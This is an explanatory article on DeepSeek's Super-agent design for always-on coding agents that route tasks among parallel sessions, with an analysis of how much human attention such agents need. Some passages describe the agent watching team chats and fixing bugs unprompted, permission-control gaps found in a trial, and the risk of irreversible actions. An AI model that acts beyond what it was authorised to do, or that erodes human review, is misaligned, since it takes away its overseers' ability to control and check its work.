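# DeepSeek's Super-agent and the aim of reducing human coordination of AI agents

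## What DeepSeek published

Super-agent is a design for an AI agent that stays online all the time, runs many tasks in parallel and appears to its users as one agent. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published the design on 31 October 2026 in an article by its Harness team, which builds its agent software. The article's title translates as "Exploring the design of Super-agent: towards more autonomous agent systems". The Chinese financial portal Eastmoney (东方财富网) reprints the text in its report *DeepSeek发布全新Agent架构* (2026). With the article, the team released the code of dsh-superagent, a working prototype that does programming work for a software team.

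DeepSeek's Super-agent is meant to spare people the work of coordinating AI agents, which involves handing out tasks, switching between conversations, carrying information between them and tracking progress. DeepSeek gives the rule in the prototype's manual, quoted in *DeepSeek Super-Agent takes coding work from GitHub and team chats* (Constantin, 2026): "Take as little human attention as possible, and give as much value as possible."

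The two halves of that rule can conflict. An agent that never spoke up would take up no attention but would be useless, while one that posted every idea in a group chat would interrupt everyone in it. According to Constantin, DeepSeek warns in a separate document on the project's philosophy that an agent working for a whole team can also waste the whole team's attention. The agent therefore acts only when someone asks, or when a written team rule gives it standing permission to start a kind of work nobody has requested.

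### How a coding agent works

Any such agent is built around a language model, which takes in text, and often images or sound, and returns text. The model cannot by itself run a program or keep a record of what it did yesterday. Other software, which engineers call the harness, has to do that. *Agent Harness*, an online guide, gives the equation "Agent = Model + Harness" and counts as harness all code and configuration that is not the model.

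Suppose a developer types that the export button crashes on empty files. The harness sends the model that sentence with standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns a tool call, a short structured text that requests a search of the code for the word "export". The harness checks that its permissions allow the search, runs it, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The next tool call might open a file, and later ones might change a line and run the project's tests. If a test fails, the error message is also added to the conversation, and the model can use it in the next round. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call.

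DeepSeek's article calls this cycle by its common name, the ReAct loop, short for reasoning and acting. The agent must act, wait for the result, and then act again. If the tests take ten minutes, the loop pauses for ten minutes, and a new instruction has to wait or interrupt it. The Harness team sees this as a limit on how much one loop can do. It adds that mixing the details of several jobs in one conversation makes the agent worse at each of them.

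A session is one continuous conversation of this kind, including everything that has gone into it. Starting a new session for each job avoids the mixing, but the sessions then share no information. *详解Super Agent* (2026), a plain-language explainer from the Chinese technology publication 字母榜, says that a conclusion reached in session A is not available in session B, and that only the user has the information from all the sessions. A developer with several sessions open therefore has to remember which facts are in which session and copy across whatever is missing.

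An agent's changes to the code also do not take effect immediately. Software teams keep their code in a repository, a shared store with a full history, often on the website GitHub. The agent works on a copy and then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to put its changes into the main version. Automated tests run on the proposal, and colleagues comment on it, sometimes line by line. The main version stays the same until somebody with the authority to do so merges the changes, so the pull request is a natural place to stop bad work.

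A harness affects the quality of a model's work as well as its convenience. An engineer at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reports that better prompts and harness design raised Claude's performance on web page design and long coding jobs well above its starting level, before both methods reached a limit. A model's performance on a task therefore depends partly on its prompts and harness. DeepSeek's publication deals only with this surrounding layer. Super-agent changes how sessions start, receive information and answer people, but not how the model is trained.

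### From the Harness team to the article

DeepSeek set up the Harness team in 2026, and job listings for it appeared in the spring. In August the company opened a developer preview of its open-source harness, DeepSeek Harness. TechNode's *Against Claude Cowork, DeepSeek opens its open-source Harness to developers* (2026) covered the preview on 14 August and, as the headline suggests, presented it as a competitor to Anthropic's agent for office work.

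On its page for the preview, DeepSeek advertises that every capability is a plugin developers can swap or recombine, including models, tools, sessions, storage, scheduling and the loop itself. According to a more detailed technical description of this design on Habr, a site for programmers, "coding agent" is too narrow a label because the software is a kit for building agents. Developers can replace sessions and loops, the parts that the later Super-agent rearranges, without rewriting the rest of DeepSeek Harness.

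The article followed on the evening of Saturday 31 October, Beijing time, on the team's official account on WeChat, the Chinese messaging service. Chinese outlets reported on it that night. *DeepSeek 重磅发布全新 Agent 架构* (2026), from the technology site ifanr (爱范儿), is time-stamped 21:59, and Eastmoney's report is time-stamped 22:35. Bloomberg and The Next Web published on 1 November, and more English-language coverage came on 2 November. Readers who found the article through those later reports often call it a November document, though the original is dated 31 October.

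Amplifying, a site that ranks AI agents, lists DeepSeek's figure of 1.54 million daily users of DeepSeek Harness on 4 November. The figure covers people who use Harness for coding and other work, and does not measure how many teams run Super-agent.

### The design, the internal instance and the public prototype

DeepSeek's Super-agent comprises a design, an agent that DeepSeek runs for its own use, and a prototype that anyone can download. Much of the press coverage describes these as a single product, but a statement about one may not apply to the others.

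The article is mainly about the design. The Harness team says in an opening note that the article discusses architecture for engineers and does not introduce existing features of DeepSeek Harness. In *DeepSeek又开源了！公布Super agent架构*, for the technology site Zhidx, 李 (2026) also calls the result closer to a new way of thinking than to a new product, and traces its ideas to scheduling, caching and the watchdog in older computer systems. A watchdog is a separate process that detects when a program has stopped making progress.

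The team wants the agent to follow changes of plan wherever the user makes them. For example, a user might agree on plan A in a chat and later switch to plan B in a comment on a pull request, and should never have to wonder which session received the change. The agent should handle new instructions without waiting for old ones to finish. It should also pick up work from events around it when the work is worth doing, keep quiet otherwise, stay online and recover from its own faults. The team argues that no single ReAct loop can manage all of this, so the design splits the job between a Router, a permanent session that talks to people and assigns tasks, and Workers, separate sessions that carry the tasks out. The team expects personal assistants that handle mail and calendars to need much the same architecture.

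DeepSeek also uses a Super-agent internally, running on DeepSeek Harness. The company says the agent helps every day to reproduce and fix bugs, respond to code review and develop DeepSeek Harness itself. It also monitors group chats where employees mention problems with the software. When a message looks like a bug report, the agent tries to reproduce the bug in the background, looks for the cause and opens a pull request with a fix, even if nobody has addressed the agent.

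The team illustrates this with two screenshots. One shows a task that moves between a chat and a pull request, and the other shows a repair the agent made unprompted. They are good evidence that the agent can do these things, but not of how often it does them well, because the team picked the examples and a screenshot of one good repair doesn't show the repairs that colleagues rejected.

The public prototype is narrower. It serves one GitHub repository and can also monitor Feishu, ByteDance's workplace chat app. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek team open-sources proactive coding agent research prototype* (2026), it runs as a bundle for DeepSeek Harness, turns an authorised request into a work item, gives the task its own working directory and session, and returns the result, such as a pull request, to the conversation where the request came up. A web panel shows matters that need a person's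 attention. The code has an MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and resell it if they keep the copyright notice.

According to TechNode, the prototype grew out of the Harness team's daily work, so it is related to the internal agent. Constantin, citing the repository's introductory README file, reports that the public code differs from the internal version and does not yet include some ideas in the article. DeepSeek calls the release a research prototype and "not an official DeepSeek product", so teams that adopt it will probably have to maintain it themselves.

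The difference is clearest in unprompted work, which drew the headlines. Pogorelec (2026), in *DeepSeek open-sources Super-Agent, a coding agent that watches team chats for work*, explains that by default the prototype assesses chat messages that are not addressed to it and records whether it would have accepted the work, but does not start it. New users will therefore at first get a list of what it would have done, rather than fixes for the bugs their colleagues complain about in chat. DeepSeek advises reading these records before switching to automatic acceptance. People also do the merging, unless the team names another account for it.

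*DeepSeek Wants Coding Agents to Stop Waiting for Instructions* (Smith, 2026) describes the open-source prototype as one that "can initiate bug fixes without direct prompting". The prototype does this only after a team has given permission. DeepSeek says its internal agent already initiates bug fixes without direct prompting.

The prototype is also the version that outsiders can test. The Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网) published a hands-on trial, *DeepSeek 让 AI 管理 AI，我们实测了super-agent*, on 1 December 2026. It put the cost of the model calls at 3.99 yuan, well under one US dollar, but found clear gaps in human intervention and permission control. These gaps are reasons for caution about running the public code, but the trial does not show whether DeepSeek's internal agent has them too or whether they are inherent in the design.

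### A challenge to Claude Code

Many English-language readers first learned of the release from Bloomberg's account. *DeepSeek Drops Enhanced Coding Agent With Aim To Rival Anthropic* (2026), a version of that account published by Deccan Chronicle, says DeepSeek aims to challenge Claude Code, Anthropic's popular coding agent, with an open-source product that can watch developers' group chats and suggest solutions "without being summoned". Bloomberg takes that ability from the WeChat article and attributes it to the open-source release, so it also treats the internal agent and the prototype as the same system.

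Constantin, citing Bloomberg, writes that DeepSeek created the Harness team to take on the coding tools of American labs. But the alternative to Claude Code is DeepSeek Harness, and the Super-agent prototype is an experimental addition to it. 字母榜 suggests a closer comparison with Claude Duet, an Anthropic assistant still in preview, which reads a user's mail and calendar, prepares a morning briefing and gets in touch when something important turns up. Duet and Super-agent both start from the idea of an agent that does not wait for a command.

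The Harness team justifies the design by arguing that models now need less supervision on each task, so the limit on running many tasks is now how many the person in charge can follow. The team has observed that one person can usually follow only three to five active sessions at once.

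## Is human attention the bottleneck?

In the article, which Eastmoney reprints, the Harness team argues that the past year's coding agents have shown that a model with tools can solve complex problems, with less and less monitoring and step-by-step help. It adds that models have become better at working alongside other agents, making it feasible for software to organise several sessions. But products still treat the single session as the basic unit of work, so users with several jobs under way must track several sessions, and can usually manage only three to five. The team concludes that the model's ability limits what an agent can do on one task, while human attention limits how many tasks can run at once.

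The team also considers a simpler remedy, connecting an ordinary agent to chat and email without changing anything else. But that agent would still have the limits of a single loop, and it would stop whenever the developer's computer went offline. The team thinks it would also need a lot of manual upkeep, which takes human attention too.

According to the article, users manage sessions by hand largely out of habit, which product designers inherited from the interfaces of language models. Such an interface typically receives the whole conversation with each call, and chat products put that conversation in a window, with a new window for each topic. The team says current designs use the session both to hold the model's context and to let users organise their projects. It wants to separate these two uses so that sessions become an internal detail of the software.

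This account of where sessions came from is plausible, but users may still benefit from controlling them. A developer can abandon a conversation that has gone wrong and start again. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) reports experiments in which clearing a single agent's context gave it a faster start and, on one task, closed most of its gap with a group of agents working in parallel. If software takes over the sessions, it also has to determine when a clean start is worthwhile.

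### Where three to five comes from

The Harness team introduces the figure with the words "as we have observed", without saying how many people it watched, what they were working on or what counts as following a session. The figure is an informal observation by people who build agent software and use it all day. That makes it a reasonable starting point for a design but weak evidence of a general human limit.

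Reports that repeated the figure dropped some of its qualifications. Global Times' *DeepSeek unveils ‘Super-agent’ design to handle multiple tasks in parallel* (2026) attributes the figure to the team but leaves out "usually", so three to five reads as a fixed maximum. 钱, 张 and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSeek发布最新Agent架构 让AI指挥AI*, keep "usually" but do not mention that the figure is the team's own observation.

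Research from outside DeepSeek finds similar numbers. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at Microsoft Research who regularly run several coding sessions at once. Eight said they most often had three sessions open, and most worked with two to four. The highest number they had ever run ranged from three to eight, although one participant described a cloud setup for handing small, isolated issues to 20 sessions. The sample is small, and half the participants were PhD interns. The researchers also invited only people with extensive experience of running more than two sessions, so less experienced developers may well run fewer.

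Most of these developers began running parallel sessions to fill the time they spent waiting for an agent to finish. Some no longer have any idle time. One participant, who runs five or six things at a time, reported "pretty much always answering questions from the machine" or trying to redirect it. Others missed the moment when an agent stalled or needed an answer, forgot which session was working on which feature, or struggled to resume their work after an interruption. Long and colleagues describe these workarounds as brittle and exhausting. They do not quantify the time lost to each switch, but the interviews support DeepSeek's point that keeping track of sessions is work in itself.

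The upper end is higher in the first-person accounts that *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) quotes. One writer reports working on three to eight projects at a time, depending on complexity. Another describes running three to eight agents in a grid of nine terminal windows, most of them working in the same folder. The first writer saves big jobs for moments of distraction, and had four running in the background while writing, each likely to take one to two hours. This helps explain the spread, because a person can run more agents if each can be left alone for longer.

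### The fan-out formula

Researchers who study people supervising robots worked out this relationship about two decades ago. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), and Jacob Crandall and colleagues, in *Validating Human-Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (2005), use the term fan-out for the number of robots one person can operate at once. It depends on how long a robot can work usefully on its own, and on how much of the operator's time it then needs. Applied to AI agents, the formula is:

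agents per person = 1 + unattended time / attention time

Suppose a coding agent works for 16 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of a developer's attention. During those 16 minutes, the developer can attend to four other agents for 4 minutes each, which makes five agents in total. The first agent is ready again when the developer finishes with the fifth.

The 4 minutes can include both coordination, which Super-agent is meant to take over, and review, which means judging whether the agent's work is correct, wanted and safe to accept. Suppose each takes 2 minutes and software takes over all the coordination. Attention time then falls to 2 minutes, and the limit rises to 1 + 16/2, or nine agents. Better coordination software cannot raise it further, because only review time is left.

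The number of agents is a less useful measure than it looks. The results a developer can handle in an hour equal 60 divided by the minutes of attention each one needs. Five agents on a 20-minute cycle produce 15 results an hour at 4 minutes each, and nine agents on an 18-minute cycle produce 30 at 2 minutes each. If the agents could work alone for an hour instead of 16 minutes, the developer could run 16 of them at 4 minutes each, but would still handle only 15 results an hour. Each result might be a bigger piece of work, though that depends on the model.

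A better model can reduce the attention each task needs, for example by making fewer mistakes. This complicates DeepSeek's distinction between a single task, which is limited by the model, and many tasks, which are limited by human attention. A team with a busy developer can therefore get more done by improving coordination, using a model that needs less correction, or giving agents larger jobs that take no longer to review.

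The formula also implies that if attention limited developers to three to five sessions, each agent would run alone for two to four times as long as it needs attention. A team can check this by timing its own work for a few days. If its agents run alone for ten times as long as they need attention and its developers still have only four sessions open, something other than attention is the limit.

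This simple model assumes that all agents are alike and independent of one another, that there is a steady supply of suitable tasks, and that the developer has no other work. It also assumes that the agents need attention one at a time. In practice two may finish together, and one has to wait. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell, in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), add waiting time to the formula for this reason, including the time before an operator notices that an aircraft needs help. Any such delay lowers the number of agents a person can usefully run, so the figures of five and nine are upper limits.

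Attention time will also probably change as the number of agents grows, because someone who returns to one of nine tasks may need longer to remember it than someone who returns to one of three. The formula doesn't measure how well the developer uses the time. Effective software shortens attention time, but so do careless reviews and what one developer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* calls "YOLO mode", in which the tool approves every action by default. Careless reviews and YOLO mode therefore raise the calculated number of agents even if the code gets worse.

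### How much of the attention is coordination?

The example assumed that coordination takes half of the developer's attention. DeepSeek's case depends heavily on that share, because even perfect coordination by Super-agent would make little difference if the share were small.

The best evidence so far comes from the second part of Long and colleagues' work, in which they built and tested a coordination tool. Like Super-agent, the tool takes over some of the tracking, but the developer still deals with each session. A planning screen shows which tasks depend on others, a logger records what each agent has done, and a dashboard shows which sessions need an answer. Sixteen developers each did matched sets of short coding tasks with and without the tool. With it, they completed tickets 63% faster and supervised on average one more agent at peak. They also reported spending less effort on tracking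 and switching, and 14 of the 16 preferred the tool to their usual setup.

If attention had been the only limit, a 63% rise in output would mean that each ticket needed about 39% less attention. This is a rough inference from short tasks and a small group, and better planning may have helped in other ways. Even so, it suggests that coordination takes up a substantial part of developers' time and that software can reduce it, which supports DeepSeek's position.

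However, the developers did not feel significantly more in control of the agents or more successful at redirecting them. Long and colleagues conclude that making parallel work easier to follow does not by itself make it easier to verify. A developer can tell from an overview that a task has finished, but has to look at the code to judge the result.

Reading the code and what the agent wrote while working takes time. Long and colleagues cite research in which coding agents produced 34 to 47 tokens (the small pieces of text that models work with) a second, while an average adult reads about five. They also cite Anthropic's figure that one user request leads to roughly 12 actions and 3,200 words from Claude. At the average silent reading speed of 238 words a minute, reading all of this would take more than 13 minutes. Few developers would do so, and earlier research suggests that many skim or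 ignore long records of what an agent did. But the figure gives an idea of how long thorough review could take, and the table applies it to the invented example.

| Coordination per result | Review per result | Agents per person | Results per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 2 minutes | 5 | 15 |
| none | 2 minutes | 9 | 30 |
| 2 minutes | 13 minutes | 2.1 | 4 |
| none | 13 minutes | 2.2 | 4.6 |

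*All four rows assume that an agent works unattended for 16 minutes.*

Removing coordination doubles the output when review takes 2 minutes, but adds only about 15% when it takes 13. A team that accepts small fixes after a quick look could therefore gain much more from Super-agent than one that reads every change closely.

The two kinds of work may also be harder to separate than they appear in the table. For *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers use agents on their own projects and asked them to draw how they supervised the work. The resulting framework has seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching the agent, fixing things by hand and updating reusable instructions. Coordination software could take over much of the monitoring and make better use of the waiting, but reviewing and teaching require someone who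 knows what the change is for.

According to Park and colleagues, developers have to maintain their own understanding of the agent's work throughout these stages, and effort at one stage changes how much they must do at a later one. A developer who has been checking on a session already knows something about the change when reviewing it. One who sees only the finished pull request may first have to work out what happened. If removing 2 minutes of coordination made each review a minute longer, the example would give about six agents instead of nine.

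### Limits that better coordination would not remove

Human attention may not be the first limit a team reaches, because some programming work does not divide well. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which compares the source code of eleven coding harnesses, advises developers to use a single agent until they can identify an exploration phase where parallel work is clearly better. It cites a warning by Hadfield and colleagues that most coding offers fewer truly parallel tasks than research does, and that multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

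*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* reports more favourable results for groups of agents. In one comparison, on ten tasks from the ProgramBench benchmark, a group of Claude agents scored 4.7 points higher than a single agent and cost 3.1 times as much. The gain came from the hard tasks. In longer runs, the group was ahead after the same amount of time, unless an edit broke code that other parts depended on. Such edits caused more test failures for groups than for single agents.

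These experiments divide one task among several agents, whereas Super-agent mainly runs separate tasks side by side. 字母榜 makes the same distinction in response to a recent Anthropic article, which it says found a single agent more efficient than many subagents. The objection is fair, since a bug in the export button and a mistake in the login page may be unrelated. But separate tasks in one repository can involve the same code. Token use is another limit, as DeepSeek acknowledges that running many sessions consumes more tokens. 字母榜 describes the design as trading tokens for human time and attention. That trade makes sense for a team whose developers are overloaded, but much less for one with few independent tasks waiting.

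### People as decision-makers

DeepSeek expects people to move up from the details of execution to "higher-level decisions and acceptance", and it presents Super-agent as a way to give them time for both. On this view, the design has not failed if the amount people can review remains a limit, because reviewing is what people should be doing. 字母榜 says more bluntly that people should not have to act as secretaries to AI.

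The reply is convincing about coordination only. Copying facts from one session to another takes time that a developer could spend judging the result, and Long and colleagues' experiment suggests that software can recover some of that time. DeepSeek's timing results also suggest this, but they do not show how much review people would still have to do. According to 钱 and colleagues, DeepSeek's experiment did not assess the quality of real code.

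Whether acceptance becomes easier depends on what the agent sends. When DeepSeek's internal agent investigates a bug nobody has asked it to fix, its policy is to open a pull request only if it has confirmed the problem and found a simple repair. Simple repairs should be quick to review, which brings a team closer to the top half of the table than the bottom. But these unplanned pull requests also add to the review queue, so a team already behind on its reviews would gain little from such an agent until the team catches up.

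## How the system takes over coordination

DeepSeek's internal agent has a written rule for when a colleague reports a bug in the team's group chat without mentioning the agent or asking anyone for anything. 爱范儿 gives the rule as "silently reproduce and fix". It would apply, for example, to a message saying that the export button crashes on empty files.

With an ordinary coding agent, a developer would have to notice the message, decide it deserves attention, open a session, explain the bug, check on progress and pass on whatever colleagues say later. In Super-agent, software does these jobs.

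### From chat message to task

A normal session waits for a person to type something, but Super-agent takes most of its input from events around it, which DeepSeek calls Triggers. They include chat messages, emails, calendar reminders, code comments and automated test results. 李 describes them as semi-structured, meaning they combine free text with some fixed details. The export message might arrive with its sender, time and chat name, and nobody has to spot it and copy it into a session.

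Most group chat messages have nothing to do with the agent, and having a language model read them all would be slow and expensive, so ordinary code filters them first. It checks only facts that need no interpretation, such as where a message came from and whether its sender is on a list of approved people or bots. The team can set the code to ignore a source, such as a lunch group, to let through only explicit requests from it, or to treat everything from it as a possible task. The export message passes the filter if it comes from a user feedback chat with the last of these settings.

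A language model then reads the remaining messages, along with their context and the team's written rules, and judges whether any of them needs action. Code would struggle with this because a message like "Export is driving me mad today" could be a bug report or a complaint about a slow connection, and the answer may depend on what the sender wrote five minutes earlier. The team writes the model's instructions in plain language, so adding a rule means editing a prompt.

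The two filters replace the person who used to read the chat and pick out the bugs. 李 traces them to an old idea in computing, in which a fast path handles common, predictable cases and a slow path handles everything else. A team can use the same idea to maintain its filters. If the model keeps reaching the same verdict on the same kind of message, such as a nightly notice from a bot, the team can move that verdict into code. Code costs almost nothing to run and applies the same rule every time, whereas the model may accept one bug report and pass over another that is nearly identical. Errors in the code are also easier to trace, because a developer can find the setting responsible.

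### What the Router does

Once the export message has passed both filters, the Router checks whether a Worker is already dealing with the same crash. If so, the Router sends the message to that Worker. Otherwise it creates a new Worker and assigns the bug to it. A developer no longer has to open a session, write the first instructions or remember whether another session is already working on the problem.

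The Router does no task work itself, because every conversation with users and every decision that concerns more than one task goes through it. If it ran the export tests, urgent questions would have to wait, and details of the export bug would crowd its context. According to 李, the team suggests that the Router may not even need Bash, the tool coding agents use to run commands on a computer. Removing the tool is more reliable than telling the Router not to use it, since a model can fail to follow an instruction.

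The Harness team has found the Router's decisions simpler than they might seem, and says a lighter model is often good enough and faster. It recommends the strongest model for the Workers, whose sessions determine the quality of the code. This division makes sense, but the Router's mistakes can still be expensive. If it assigns two messages about the same crash to different Workers, both will investigate the crash using the strongest model. A team that wants to save money on the Router should first try the lighter model on some of its old messages and count the wrong assignments.

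### How one Router keeps up

The team uses batching to keep the single session that receives every new event from becoming a bottleneck. While the model is working on one call, new Triggers wait, and the next call includes all of them. This saves time because a language model processes its input in parallel but generates its output one token at a time. The Router's input is long and its output is short, so including a few more Triggers adds little time to a call.

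For example, suppose a Router call takes 4 seconds plus half a second for each Trigger. Handling Triggers one by one would take 4.5 seconds each, so the Router could manage about 13 a minute. If 60 arrived every minute, the queue would grow without end. With batching, it settles at eight Triggers per call. A call with eight Triggers takes 8 seconds, and eight new ones arrive in that time. In general, with the arrival rate in Triggers per second:

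Triggers per call = arrival rate × fixed time / (1 − arrival rate × extra time per Trigger)

The formula also shows where batching stops helping. At 110 Triggers a minute, the same Router would have to handle 88 Triggers per call, and each call would take 48 seconds. A model would probably start to confuse them well before that. According to the article, batch size is limited by the context and by how much the model can handle accurately in one round. The arithmetic assumes a steady flow, but real messages come in bursts. Batching suits bursts well, since the Router can answer quickly when few Triggers arrive and combine them when many do. DeepSeek's own measurements also show a saving.

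The team says one Router session is enough for its current size. A larger organisation could put several layers of filters in front of the Router or divide its work among several sessions. Adding sessions lets the system handle more events, but each session then holds a smaller share of the total information. The team expects this trade-off to last until somebody solves the problem of shared memory. The promise that users never have to wonder which session has which information may therefore be harder to keep in a large company.

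### How the Router differs from a lead agent

Many harnesses already have a lead agent that divides a job among subagents, which are helper sessions that each handle one part. DeepSeek Harness can also divide jobs. The developer blog Tenten describes the harness's Workflow feature, in which a short script starts the subagents, runs independent checks at the same time and can pass one stage's output to the next. The feature suits code review because one subagent can check the boundaries between modules while another checks error handling.

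A lead agent that divides a job in this way has to understand it in detail. The parts usually depend on one another, so the lead agent must plan them, coordinate them often and do a lot of reasoning itself. The Router only has to recognise that the export crash and a mistake on the login page are separate tasks, without working out how to fix either, so a lighter model may be enough for a Router when it would not be enough for a lead agent.

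The difference is in what the session does, and the software may be the same. According to 李, an agent team also counts as this two-layer design if a prompt restricts its lead to talking to people and giving each member a separate task. A Worker can also use subagents for a difficult bug, or be an entire agent team, without any change to the Router. Developers who already use agent teams could therefore try the Router idea with a new prompt before installing anything.

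### Sending later messages straight to the Worker

Minutes after reporting the crash, the colleague adds that it happens only with CSV files. With ordinary sessions, a developer would have to find the right session and paste in the new message. The Router could do this instead, but it would need another model call for every follow-up message.

DeepSeek avoids the extra calls with subscriptions. A Thread is all the messages on one chat topic, all the comments on one pull request, or all the emails in one exchange. When the Router creates a Worker for the export bug, the Worker subscribes to the Thread where the bug came up. Ordinary code then delivers each new message in that Thread directly to the Worker. The Router can still observe these messages, but it only has to decide what to do about events that no Worker has subscribed to. In DeepSeek's experiment, this reduced the Router's workload.

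If the colleague then describes a different bug in the same Thread, the Worker can pass that message back to the Router or end its subscription. The Worker therefore has to decide where one task ends and another begins, with only one task in its context. It might treat the new bug as part of the old one and produce a larger, muddled change. People in the chat can reduce this risk by starting a new topic for each problem.

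A Worker can subscribe to several Threads, and several Workers can subscribe to the same one. For example, the export Worker might follow the original chat topic and, later, its own pull request. If automated tests fail on that pull request, the Worker receives the result directly, so nobody has to forward the error.

### How Workers find conflicts

Parallel agents can interfere with one another's work. In *The Orchestration Tax is You*, the software engineer Osmani points out that starting an agent takes almost no effort, but someone must later check its result and reconcile it with the other agents' changes. Super-agent is meant to take over part of that reconciliation.

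Workers do not normally send messages to one another. Suppose the export Worker is changing a pull request while a second Worker prepares an answer to a reviewer's question about it. Both subscribe to the pull request's Thread, so both receive an event when the code changes, and the second Worker can check whether its answer is still right. The Router passes information between tasks in the few cases where they need more coordination.

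The article claims only that shared Threads give Workers a chance to discover and resolve conflicts. They don't help much when a conflict spans two Threads. For example, one Worker might rename a function in one pull request while another Worker adds code that uses the old name in a different pull request. Each pull request passes its tests, but the program breaks once somebody merges both. The Router can observe events from both pull requests, but it doesn't analyze the code. A team still needs to test the combined version, and a person may still have to decide which pull request to change.

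Shared Threads could also lead several Workers to answer the same person. To prevent this, the design keeps their reasoning and tool calls out of the chat and has them report their findings to the Router, which writes one reply. People in the chat therefore see only the Router's summary, which the lighter model may have written, and anyone who needs the details has to read the pull request.

### Trying a fix before anyone asks

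The Worker now creates an empty CSV file, presses the export button in a test copy of the program and checks whether it crashes. If it does, the Worker looks for the cause and tries to fix it. Nobody has asked for any of this, and the team may not have agreed that the crash matters.

DeepSeek takes the idea from speculative execution, a technique in which a processor calculates a result before it is certain to be needed and discards it if it isn't. The agent likewise does some work early, in the background, and discards it if it has no value. In DeepSeek's published example, as 爱范儿 describes it, the agent opened a pull request while colleagues were still discussing a solution in the group chat. They didn't have to decide who should look into the bug or wait for that person to find the time.

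The discarded attempts still use tokens, so if one attempt in four leads to a useful pull request, each useful one takes four attempts' worth of tokens. That may be worthwhile when bug reports are clear and developers are busy, but it isn't in a chat full of vague complaints, because most attempts will fail to reproduce anything.

Early work also has to be easy to discard. An unwanted repair in a separate copy of the code does no harm, but the agent cannot take back an email it sent while reproducing a bug. In DeepSeek's example of a personal assistant, the assistant can respond to a meeting invitation by checking the calendar, collecting background material and drafting a reply, but it then waits for the user to confirm. Teams that allow early work on code need a similar limit, such as a test environment with no access to real customers' data.

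### Delivering the fix or keeping quiet

If the Worker cannot reproduce the crash, or the repair looks complicated, the agent posts nothing in the chat. Otherwise, it opens a pull request for a person to review.

字母榜 compares this with a more talkative agent, which might announce that it is analysing the problem, give an update ten minutes later and report after half an hour that it could not reproduce the bug. Each message is short, but everyone in the group has to read it or decide to ignore it. Under DeepSeek's rule, nobody has to follow the attempt, though a colleague may later repeat an investigation the agent has already abandoned.

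Suppose the Worker finds a simple fix for the export bug, disabling the button whenever a file is empty, and opens a pull request. A reviewer comments on GitHub that users should still get a file, with the column headings and no rows. That comment is a new Trigger in a Thread the Worker subscribes to, so it goes directly to the session that wrote the first version. The session still contains the test file, the cause of the crash and the earlier message about CSV files. The Worker changes its approach, updates the pull request and reports the new plan to the Router, which can then answer correctly if somebody asks about the bug in the chat.

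A person still had to choose between a disabled button and an empty file, and that person had to know what users expect. The system only delivered the decision to the right session, so the reviewer did not have to find that session or explain the history again.

### Choosing what goes into the context

The model must be able to interpret a comment once it reaches the right session. The reviewer might write only "No, keep the headings". Without the surrounding discussion, the Worker could not determine what the reviewer was rejecting or which headings to keep.

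A developer who pastes a comment into a session usually adds this background by hand, but Super-agent has to select it automatically. Too much text crowds the context window, the limited amount a model can take in at once, and reduces the model's attention to what matters. With too little text, the model has to make extra tool calls to find the rest. The article treats the window as a cache, the small, fast memory where a computer keeps data it will probably need next.

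According to 李, the method starts with the least possible information, a short summary of the event and an identifier (a unique label for looking it up). Designers then add whatever the model is likely to need soon, such as the identifiers of closely related items, then the first 50 characters of their text. A chat message might come with the messages just before and after it and the one it replies to, and a comment on code might come with the neighbouring comments in the same discussion. DeepSeek calls this placement of text in the window "Inline".

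Anything too long or too rarely useful stays outside the window, which contains only a summary of it or a reference to it. DeepSeek calls this Spill. The simplest version cuts off a long text at a low limit and adds a way to read the rest. This works well when the important part comes first. But bug reports often end with the error message, so a Worker that does not read the rest could miss the most useful line. Colleagues can help by putting the error at the top.

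### Finding old tasks again

The Router runs permanently, so it cannot keep the full history of every task in its context window. It also receives fewer details once later messages go directly to Workers. But a user may bring up an old task at any time and expect the agent to remember it.

DeepSeek's solution is to let the model follow identifiers from one item to the next, which the article calls chained recall. Every Trigger, Thread and Worker session has an identifier and comes with the identifiers of closely related items. For example, somebody might reply to the original bug report a month later and ask whether the repair also covers spreadsheets. The Router can go from that reply to its Thread, then to the Worker that handled the bug, and then to the pull request, where it can read what finally changed. The user does not have to remember where the work happened or search for it.

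Each step takes another tool call, so a question about an old task will take longer to answer than one about a current task. The method also needs a starting point, which a reply to the old message provides but a new email that mentions "that export thing" may not. 李 says that chained recall eases the Router's loss of earlier information, a more careful claim than the promise of a colleague with an extraordinary memory in 字母榜's introduction.

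### Continuing to listen while tools run

Direct delivery has little effect if the Worker is busy. Suppose the Worker starts a ten-minute test run and the reviewer's comment arrives two minutes later. In an ordinary ReAct loop, the Worker can't read the comment until the run ends, so for the next eight minutes the computer tests a version that the reviewer has already rejected.

DeepSeek's remedy is an asynchronous loop. A slow tool call moves into the background, the session stays open to new messages, and the result comes back when it is ready. After two minutes, the Worker can read the comment, stop the tests and start on the new version. Users can also add a requirement, change direction, cancel a task or give the agent something else to do, without having to wait for a convenient moment or interrupt the loop themselves.

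爱范儿 reports that DeepSeek has already built this mechanism into DeepSeek Harness but left it off by default. Developers who try it may get outdated test results, because a Worker can edit the code while a test is running. A model that mistakes such a result for one on the new version could try to fix code that already works or miss a bug. Labelling each result with the version tested would be a sensible precaution.

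### Separating the agent from the user's computer

A coding agent that runs entirely on a laptop stops when the user closes the lid. DeepSeek's design therefore separates three things that are usually on one machine. The loop that calls the model runs in the cloud, a database stores the record of each session, and the code, files and development tools can stay on the user's computer. A small program called a daemon runs there continuously, carries out commands from the cloud and sends back the results.

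If the cloud machine restarts, the session record survives in the database, and the agent can continue from it. Nobody has to work out what the agent was doing and explain the task again.

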